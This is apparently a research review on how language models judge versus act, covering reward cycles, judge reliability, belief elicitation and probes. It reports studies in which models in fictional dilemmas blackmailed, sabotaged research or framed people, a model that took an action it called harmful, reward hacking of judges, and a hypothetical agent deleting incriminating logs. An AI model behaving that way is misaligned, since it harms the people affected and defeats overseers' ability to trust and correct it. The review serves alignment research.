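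Before calculating the reward, Liu and colleagues delete the smallest set of verdicts whose removal eliminates every cycle. They then score each response by its remaining wins minus its remaining losses. Suppose A beats B, B beats C, C beats A, and all three beat D. Before the deletion, A, B and C each score 1 and D scores −3. If the method deletes C's win over A, the scores become 2 for A, 1 for B, 0 for C and −3 for D.

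In this example, however, deleting any one of the three verdicts would break the cycle equally well, and each deletion puts a different response first. The original tie was arguably the better summary of the judge's views. With larger, overlapping cycles, one verdict may conflict with several others, which is a better reason to drop it.

To test the method, Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B on rewards from Qwen3-32B and varied how they obtained the rewards. Higher scores are better on all the benchmarks.

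| Source of the reward | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench, first turn | MT-Bench, second turn | WritingBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings | 48.5 | 8.00 | 7.45 | 8.18 |
| Comparisons | 51.4 | 7.65 | 7.23 | 8.40 |
| Comparisons with cycles removed | 52.7 | 8.00 | 7.56 | 8.42 |

Removing cycles helped a little on every test, but the results were mixed with a smaller model and a different training algorithm. There, the Arena-Hard score rose from 51.8 to 52.3, while the WritingBench score fell from 8.37 to 8.32. These differences are hard to interpret because each figure is the best score from any point in two training runs, so it can be inflated by chance. In another test, removing cycles by deleting as few verdicts as possible gave an Arena-Hard score of 52.7, compared with 51.6 for breaking cycles at random and 51.2 for leaving them in.

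The first two rows may matter more for preference reversals. With the same judge, the trained model did better on Arena-Hard after training on comparisons and better on MT-Bench after training on ratings. Arena-Hard compares responses and MT-Bench scores them, so this partly repeats Bansal and colleagues' finding that a reward does best when the test uses the same format. WritingBench is an exception, since it also uses scores but the model did better on it after training on comparisons.

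More coherent verdicts were not more accurate ones. Across four prompts for the judge, accuracy and the rate of cycles rose together:

| Judge's accuracy | Prompts with a cycle |
|---|---|
| 76.8% | 2.3% |
| 82.0% | 5.7% |
| 84.2% | 6.3% |
| 85.7% | 6.7% |

Ties could explain this pattern. A judge that declares more ties makes fewer correct picks. It also produces fewer cycles, because Liu and colleagues exclude ties when they look for cycles. Whatever the cause, a developer who chose the prompt with the fewest cycles would have chosen the least accurate judge.

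### Why optimisation magnifies a disagreement

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) found in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* that a model trained on a judge's scores can learn to write outputs that score well without being good. A disagreement between two ways of judging is therefore more serious in training than in measurement. When researchers measure a judge, they don't select responses for high scores, so a rare type of response has little effect on the result. Training makes the responses a judge scores highly more common, including those it scores too highly.

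The formula for the best compromise between reward and staying close to the reference model shows how large this effect can be. Suppose that 99% of a model's responses are sound and earn a reward of 0, while the other 1% are confident but wrong. A judge gives the wrong responses a reward of 1 when it compares responses, but would mark them down if it rated them separately. Only about 2% of random pairs contain one response of each type, so the two ways of judging would seem to agree almost perfectly. But training on the comparisons multiplies the odds of a confident but wrong response by e^(1/β).

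| β | Confident but wrong responses after training |
|---|---|
| No training | 1% |
| 1 | 2.7% |
| 0.2 | 60% |
| 0.1 | 99.6% |

Selecting the best of many responses has a similar effect without any training. If the model writes 64 responses to a prompt, there is a 47% chance that at least one is confident but wrong, and the judge will then pick it.

These numbers are based on the assumptions that training finds the best compromise, which real training rarely does, and that nobody updates the judge during training. The direction of the effect doesn't depend on those assumptions. The overall rate of agreement between ratings and comparisons is therefore weak evidence that either is safe to train on. Checking agreement on the highest-reward responses, and rechecking as the trained model changes, is more informative.

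### Whether training one mode changes the other

Methods such as RankAlign and FLORA train a model's verdicts and answers to match. Ordinary training usually targets only one of them, and the other may or may not improve with it. On maths problems it sometimes does. Training three small models to judge solutions also made them better at solving problems. The corresponding question for values is whether a model that learns to assess conduct well also behaves better.

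In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied this at Anthropic with older models, mainly Claude Sonnet 4. They gave the model fictional dilemmas where it could reach a goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime, and it did so in 22% of cases on average. They then trained copies of the model on different data.

| Further training | Amount of text (tokens) | Misbehaviour on the test |
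|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the model behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with responses that explain the model's values | About 30 million | 3% |
| More of the same | About 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to people who face dilemmas of their own | 3 million | About 1% |

Surprisingly, the last row shows that training on advice worked as well as training on 28 times as much text about dilemmas like those in the test. In the advice data, a person asks for help with a situation in which they could get what they want by breaking a rule or avoiding oversight, and the model only replies. In the test, the model itself has to act, using software tools. The model trained on advice also did best on a separate, broader audit of misbehaviour. Training on similar dilemmas lowered the test score without a comparable improvement on such audits, so developers who relied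 on it could end up with a model that still misbehaves but no longer does so in the test.

Giving advice is close to judging, because the model weighs what somebody else might do. To make the advice data, a model drafted each reply and then rewrote it to fit the relevant part of Claude's constitution, Anthropic's document on how Claude should behave. When Kutasov and colleagues left out the rewriting, misbehaviour fell only from 22% to 19%, so the content of the replies mattered far more than the advice format. Kutasov and colleagues think the rewritten data worked because it taught ethical reasoning as well as correct answers.

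Transfer has also failed in these models. Nearly all of Anthropic's safety training for the Claude 4 models consisted of conversations without tools. Kutasov and colleagues now think this is why the models behaved well in conversation but fell back on habits from their earlier training when they had to act. Adding descriptions of tools to the conversations reduced misbehaviour, even though the tools were of no use for the requests. This suggests that a model can learn to associate a standard of conduct with irrelevant features of the training setting.

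Other evidence gives less reason to expect broad transfer. Kutasov and colleagues cut blackmail from 65% to 19% by training on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AI systems. But OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* found no substantial difference in scores between a model trained on documents about aligned AI and one trained on documents about misaligned AI in realistic conversations and tasks. The two studies used different models, documents and tests, so their results don't directly contradict each other. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), a statement from another Anthropic team, Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

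Better judgment also may not lead to better conduct. In the replays of the July security test, Claude Mythos 5 took an action that it called harmful when asked. More training on such questions might have improved its answers without leading it to make the same judgment while working. Kutasov and colleagues showed that training on advice can change conduct, but their results come from fictional dilemmas in which the ethical choice is prominent, and it often isn't in long tasks.

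A more direct experiment would train one copy of a model only to assess other agents' actions and another copy only to act well in the same situations. Researchers would then test both copies at assessing and acting, including on some long tasks where nothing draws attention to the ethical choice. If the first copy improved only at assessing and the second only at acting, developers would have to train and monitor the two skills separately.

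## Which answer should count as a model's belief or value

A developer who finds that a model judges one way and acts another has to decide whether its judgments or its actions reflect what it believes or values. Philosophers have long argued about the same question for people. *The Pragmatic Metaphysics of Belief* (Schwitzgebel, 2017) describes an invented graduate student, Daniel, who sincerely says that low-wage workers deserve as much respect as well-paid ones. He tips generously and argues the point with his uncle. But he defers to doctors and engineers without thinking, and when he tries to be nice to the person clearing tables at a diner, he sounds condescending. Does Daniel believe what he says? There are at least five ways to answer such a question about a language model.

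### The considered verdict

On one view Daniel believes it, because belief is what a person affirms on reflection. Schwitzgebel calls this *intellectualism* and traces it to writers such as Saul Kripke, who held that normal speakers believe whatever they sincerely assent to on reflection. Tamar Gendler and Aaron Zimmerman defend it for cases like Daniel's, and attribute the contrary behaviour to habit, association or emotion. The best argument for it is that considered judgments respond to evidence, and connect with a person's other reasoning, better than habits do. *Against Intellectualist Theories of Belief* replies that our mental states do both only imperfectly, and prefers an account based on action.

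One view is that a model's belief is its considered verdict, meaning the answer it gives to a direct question when it has the evidence and room to reason. The replays of the July security test give this view some support, because evidence that the target was a real person changed Claude Mythos 5's answers but not its actions. If sensitivity to evidence is what distinguishes a belief, only the answers count as beliefs here.

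The obvious objection is that assent is good evidence of belief only when it is sincere. When people assert something, that gives some assurance that they are sincere. The philosopher G. E. Moore noticed that "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is" could be true, yet nobody can sensibly assert it, because asserting that it is raining presents the speaker as believing it.

*Assertion and Belief* (Zheng, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 12 models recognise this commitment. When a person called Robin asserted such a sentence, nearly all the models accepted it less often than an ordinary sentence and more often than a flat contradiction, as people do. When Robin was only reading the first half aloud from a worksheet, acceptance rose by 53 percentage points with reasoning and by 40 without it, so the models were responding to what Robin was doing as well as to her words.

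A second test found that models were inconsistent between predicting what a speaker would say and explaining what she had said. In one case, Robin has seen engineers' evidence that a glass walkway is safe but can't bring herself to believe it. When asked what she might say, many models ruled out the paradoxical sentence and predicted she would say the walkway was unsafe. But when told that she had said the paradoxical sentence, the same models accepted her situation as an explanation for it. Some of this inconsistency may be reasonable, since a listener has to explain an odd remark somehow. But in their written reasoning, the models often recalled a rule about the paradox instead of working out what Robin would say, and the Qwen models and Claude Haiku 5.5 mentioned Moore by name in more than 89% of it.

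These tests asked only about Robin, and a model can know that assertion commits a person to a belief without its own assertions carrying that commitment. A defender of the considered verdict could reply that sincerity isn't needed, as long as verdicts respond to evidence and predict the model's other answers. In the best models that Smolin and Wilder tested, a single reported probability predicted most of what could be predicted about their decisions. But a defender who argues this way is relying on the verdict's link to other behaviour, and so concedes a good deal to the rival view.

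### What the model does

Schwitzgebel holds that a person believes something only if they live accordingly. His argument is openly practical. Because "belief" is one of the most important words in philosophy, he thinks it should name the most important thing it plausibly could, which is how people generally act and react. What a person affirms on reflection can be called their judgment. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2024) similarly defines believing something as being disposed to act in ways that would satisfy one's desires if it were true.

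This view is stronger if a model's stated preferences have no effect on its work. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) had seven models choose between outcomes, such as saving lives in one country or another, and fitted rankings that predicted 94% of further choices. The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition. The researchers told the models that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the entry won. Other models compared the entries without seeing that outcome.

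| Comparison | Share of wins for the first entry, excluding ties |
|---|---|
| Outcome from the top third of the model's ranking against one from the bottom third | 51.2% |
| Added instruction to make every effort against no such instruction | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer against "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome against no stated outcome | 40.5% |

The first figure is indistinguishable from chance. The models had room to improve, since a plain instruction to try harder improved their writing. The stated outcome could also affect its quality, since harmful outcomes made the writing worse. The models' choices were therefore coherent but did not act as incentives, at least in single writing tasks.

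Conduct is hard to interpret without knowing what the agent wants. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, describe beliefs, desires and actions as a triad in which any two help to predict the third. An agent that deletes a log file may want to tidy up and believe the file is useless, or it may want to hide something and believe the file would reveal it. We can usually guess what an animal wants, such as food or safety, but nobody can be as confident about a language model. Plain conversation also has no clear line between acting and speaking, so if a model contradicts itself, it isn't obvious which statement to treat as conduct.

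Smith and colleagues suggest studying agents that use tools, because an agent's actions can contradict what it says. Researchers can also change one fact at a time and see whether the agent acts differently. For example, if an agent deletes a log that contains incriminating evidence, they can rerun the task with that evidence removed. If the agent still deletes the log, that suggests it was tidying up rather than hiding evidence.

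### One state behind all the answers

A third option is to count the belief or value that best explains both the model's verdicts and its conduct. This follows from *interpretationism*, the view of Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) describes it as the view that to have beliefs and desires is to speak and act in ways that others can interpret as rational given those beliefs and desires.

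Smolin and Wilder apply this idea without claiming that it is the right theory of belief. Their results support it for capable models facing simple decisions. The degree of belief they inferred also predicted decisions under a framing they had not used to fit the formula. Using two hidden numbers instead of one brought no detectable improvement.

A critic can object that some state will always fit best, even if the answers have little in common. Hess and Levine (2024), in *How to Quantify the Coherence of a Set of Beliefs*, offer a way to measure this problem. They look for the set of probabilities that obeys the laws of probability and lies closest to the ones given. With squared differences,

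incoherence = the smallest possible value of Σ (p − q)²

where the q's are the given probabilities and the p's are coherent ones.

Gemma-2-9B's verdicts on who makes the Volvo B58 bus conflict, with 0.941 for BMW and 0.926 for Volvo. The nearest coherent pair is 0.51 and 0.49. By a theorem that Hess and Levine cite, the coherent pair is more accurate than the original whichever answer is true. Since the answer is Volvo, the squared errors add up to 0.89 for the original pair and 0.52 for the corrected one. But the corrected pair treats the two makers as about equally likely, which neither of the model's verdicts expressed. Hess and Levine accept that when incoherence is large, there may be no belief to find, or the method may have missed it.

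It is also unclear what the inferred belief belongs to. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers argues that people talk to something tied to the memory of one conversation, rather than to the model in the abstract, and that it has "quasi-beliefs" and "quasi-desires". Smolin and Wilder's results suggest that a belief belongs partly to the model and partly to the conversation. Answers given after one piece of reasoning generally best predicted other answers that followed the same reasoning, but they also helped to predict answers that followed different reasoning about the same case.

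### Representations inside the network

The most direct approach would be to find the belief inside the network. This is attractive because it might expose a model that hides its beliefs in both its words and its actions. Researchers often use a *probe*, a small classifier that uses the network's internal state as it processes a statement to estimate whether the statement is true. Early probes were somewhat more accurate than the models' own answers, which led some researchers to say that models "lie".

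Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Dissonance*, tested that interpretation on GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, two early open models. They compared the models' answers with simple probes on questions from web searches (BoolQ), science exams (SciQ) and true or false claims (CREAK), and sorted the disagreements into three kinds:

- *Confabulation*: the model is confidently wrong and the probe is unsure.
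- *Deception*: the model is confidently wrong and the probe is confidently right. The name comes from earlier work and implies no intent.
- *Heterogeneity*: the model and the probe do well on different questions.

| GPT-J | BoolQ | SciQ | CREAK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's answers | 61.8% | 84.1% | 50.4% |
| Probe | 62.5% | 88.6% | 71.0% |
| Both combined | 62.7% | 90.5% | 71.3% |

Deception in this sense was common only on CREAK, where the probes also made many errors. The probes' main advantage was calibration, meaning their confidence matched how often they were right.

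An invented example shows how this can raise accuracy without revealing a lie. Suppose that a model and a probe are both confident and right on 50 of 100 questions. On the other 50, the model is still confident but right only 20 times, while the probe gives its top answer a 60% probability and is right 30 times. The probe scores 80% and the model 70%, but the probe never confidently contradicts the model.

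The comparison was also uneven, because the probes learned from many labelled examples and the models answered with none. When Liu and colleagues trained GPT-2 XL on the same kind of examples, its answers were more accurate than the probe's by 6.9 points on SciQ and 4.0 on CREAK, and less accurate by 1.7 on BoolQ. The probes' advantage over models without this training therefore need not come from knowledge that the models had but didn't use in their answers.

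In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) ask for four things before an internal signal counts as a belief. It should be accurate, coherent, and uniform across subjects, and there should be evidence that the network uses it. Coherence is not enough because many signals have it. For example, a probe that detected only the word "not" could give opposite values to a statement and its negation, as a truth probe should.

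In more recent work, Smith and colleagues describe a problem that better probes would not solve. To test a deception detector, researchers need examples in which they already know what the model believes. But a prompt that seems to make a model lie may instead change its belief or start a role-play, so two contradictory statements could both be honest. In addition, a probe will work in new situations only if the network represents deception in much the same way each time. Training a false belief into a model does not avoid these difficulties, since researchers must still check whether the training worked.

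The best defence of the internal view is to test whether the model uses the signal. If changing the signal changes the model's answers and actions as a change of belief should, there is a reason to count the signal as a belief that a probe's accuracy alone doesn't provide. But this defence still relies on behaviour. Smith and colleagues themselves count a belief as real to the extent that it predicts behaviour, and think that a model could have one without any easily identified representation of it.

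### No answer at all

If people construct many preferences while answering, a model's conflicting answers may not reflect any preference it already had. Tumulty argues in *Managing Mismatch Between Belief and Behavior* that some statements about what a person believes are neither determinately true nor determinately false. Schwitzgebel (2010) describes people who act contrary to a belief they profess as in between believing and not believing it, in *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*. If the same applies to a model that rates A higher and then picks B, the question of which it really prefers has no answer.

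*Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026) provides the best evidence that a model's preferences are not always created by the question. Each model was trained with a prompt that described it as an ordinary person talking with a counsellor, and it learned reactions that fit a belief, such as being worthless. In all 30 combinations of model and setting tested later, the model chose that belief more often than chance from among others that were equally positive or negative. Some behaviour on unrelated tasks also changed. A preference created entirely by the question would not carry over like this.

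Those beliefs came from deliberate training, however, so they show that a model can hold a stable attitude, but not that it has one on every subject. They also fit another of Tumulty's points, that describing someone as having an attitude can help create it. The "no answer" view is most convincing for questions such as which of two numbers a model would "personally fancy", where no single ranking fits the choices well.

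### Tests for answers with no known true value

Economists have had to judge whether people's survey answers are credible without knowing the true answers. For example, clean rivers have no market price, so researchers ask households whether they would vote for a cleaner river at a given cost. In *Validity Without Ground Truth*, Alexander and Kling (2026) adapt economists' credibility checks to language models and try them on a published survey about water quality.

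| Kind of validity | Question | How the trial addressed it |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Does the task ask what it claims to ask? | It used the published wording but removed the name of the quality scale, to make recall less likely |
| Construct, theoretical | Do answers respond to what should matter, and in the right direction? | Support should fall as the cost rises; value should rise with income and with the size of the improvement |
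| Construct, convergent | Do different measures of the same value agree? | It compared two statistical estimates, two question formats, and models with people |
| Criterion | Do answers match something closer to the truth, such as real payments? | Not assessed, because a model never pays |

A preference reversal is a failure of convergent validity, since two ways of measuring the same preference disagree.

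Alexander and Kling asked six models to advise a four-person household on whether to vote for each policy. The policies combined three levels of improvement with three regions, and cost between $20 and $3,000 a year in tax for five years. They repeated each question ten times at three household incomes, for 16,200 votes in all. They defined a policy's value as the lowest tax at which fewer than half of the votes were "yes".

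Two of the older models failed the simplest test because they recommended "yes" almost regardless of cost. For a household with an income of $75,000, Claude Haiku 4.5 recommended "yes" every time in the first round of 600 votes, even at $3,000 a year, and GPT-4o mini recommended it 87% of the time at that price. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o responded to cost for a distant river system but hardly at all for the household's own. In five of eight comparisons, they also valued a whole region less than the local area it contained.

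The two newest models, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra, passed every theoretical test that could be scored, though many comparisons passed by default because support never fell below half within the range of prices. Their valuations averaged about four and six times as high as people's, respectively, and rose too steeply with income. In the most extreme case, raising income from $35,000 to $75,000 multiplied the valuation by more than five, while a typical person's valuation would less than double. Alexander and Kling conclude that the newest models' answers are coherent but not necessarily right.

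The comparison between question formats covered only the four older models. When asked for the most the household should pay, Haiku gave median answers between $575 and $1,650. In the vote, it accepted $3,000 every time, even though the household's income was lower. These answers conflict, since a maximum of $1,650 implies rejecting $3,000. The two options always appeared in the same order, so a habit of answering "yes" could explain the conflict.

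### A preference or a prediction

The models were advising a household, so they should have estimated what the policy was worth to that household. If they had been stating their own values instead, a model that cared more than people do about clean rivers would not have been wrong. Many studies of model judges leave unclear which kind of answer the model should give, because "Which response is better?" can mean either which response the model prefers or which one it predicts a grader will like.

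Researchers can begin to separate a model's own preference from its prediction of a reader's preference by describing different readers in the prompt, as in the test proposed for GPT-4o's summaries, and also asking what the model itself prefers. Suppose a model picks a plain summary over an ornate one. Researchers could tell it in one conversation that the reader loves plain prose and in another that the reader loves ornate prose, each time asking which summary the reader would prefer and which the model prefers. If the model predicts well, its answer about the reader will change. If its answer about itself changes too, the supposed preference is probably another prediction, or an attempt to please.

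A second answer that never changes is better evidence of a preference, but it isn't conclusive. Training may have taught the model to give the answers one particular grader would reward, no matter whom the prompt describes. To rule this out, researchers would have to change what the model has learned about its grader, then check whether its "own" preference changes too.

### Choosing by purpose

Schwitzgebel observes that we attribute beliefs both to report what a person would say and to predict and explain what they will do. What people say and do usually agree. Someone who believes that class starts at two will say so and turn up at two. When they disagree, the useful answer depends on why we are asking. Developers have at least four reasons to ask what a model believes or values, and these reasons favour different elicitation modes.

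The best way to predict a model's behaviour is to observe it in tasks as close as possible to the ones it will do. These measurements should be checked for criterion validity, meaning whether they predict behaviour in new tasks, ideally including real use. Mythos 5's answers to direct questions about harm would have been a poor guide to its actions, and the choices in Zhou and Ackerman's experiment would have been a poor guide to effort. Observed behaviour can also mislead if the model recognises a test or fails for lack of skill. For a single decision, a strong model's reported probability is a substitute that is easier to obtain.

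When developers use a model to check outputs, the accuracy of its verdicts matters much more than whether it believes them. A yes/no check is a sensible first step where the model judges more accurately than it generates. Developers should measure separately how often it accepts right answers and how often it rejects wrong ones, using wrong answers that are close to right. A single verdict is least reliable on the model's own plausible mistakes, where agreement between generator and validator looks most reassuring. A probe or a different model may help if it makes mistakes on different questions. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, combining the probe with the model's answer did better than the probe alone in four of six cases.

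Supplying a reward is different because the reward will shape another model. If the aim is to satisfy users, the judge should predict their preferences, and the developer should collect both ratings and comparisons from it and check each against the judgments of people who use the responses as users do. When the ratings and comparisons favour different responses, there is a good case for withholding the reward or asking people again. If the aim is to enforce a written standard, the judge should apply that standard, even where users would prefer something else. Asking only which response is "better" mixes these aims with the judge's own taste. In either case, the developer has to validate the judge again during training, because optimisation favours responses that the judge overrates.

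Reporting a model's own interests is the hardest purpose to serve, because it isn't clear that current models have any. *AI Wellbeing* argues that under several theories, some language agents have desires. One example is a simulated character with the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party, whose many conversations make little sense unless one assumes that goal. A model's considered report, given freely and repeated across conversations, seems the natural place to start, since asking it to choose between outcomes misses any interest the researcher didn't think to list.

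But self-reports are easy to train. In *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, models trained to believe they were worthless stated a need of their own less often than models trained to believe they were worthy. The difference was 12.5 to 15.3 percentage points in four of the sets of models tested. A developer could therefore train a model to stop mentioning needs without removing any underlying needs, or to mention needs it did not have.

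Before relying on such a report, researchers would want to check that it stays the same when the wording, role or listener changes. They would also want to see the model give up something, such as a better score on a task, to get what it says it needs. If Chalmers is right about conversations, they must also decide whether the interest belongs to the model or only to the conversation in which it appeared. Comparing reports before and after each stage of training would show which ones the developer had trained into the model.
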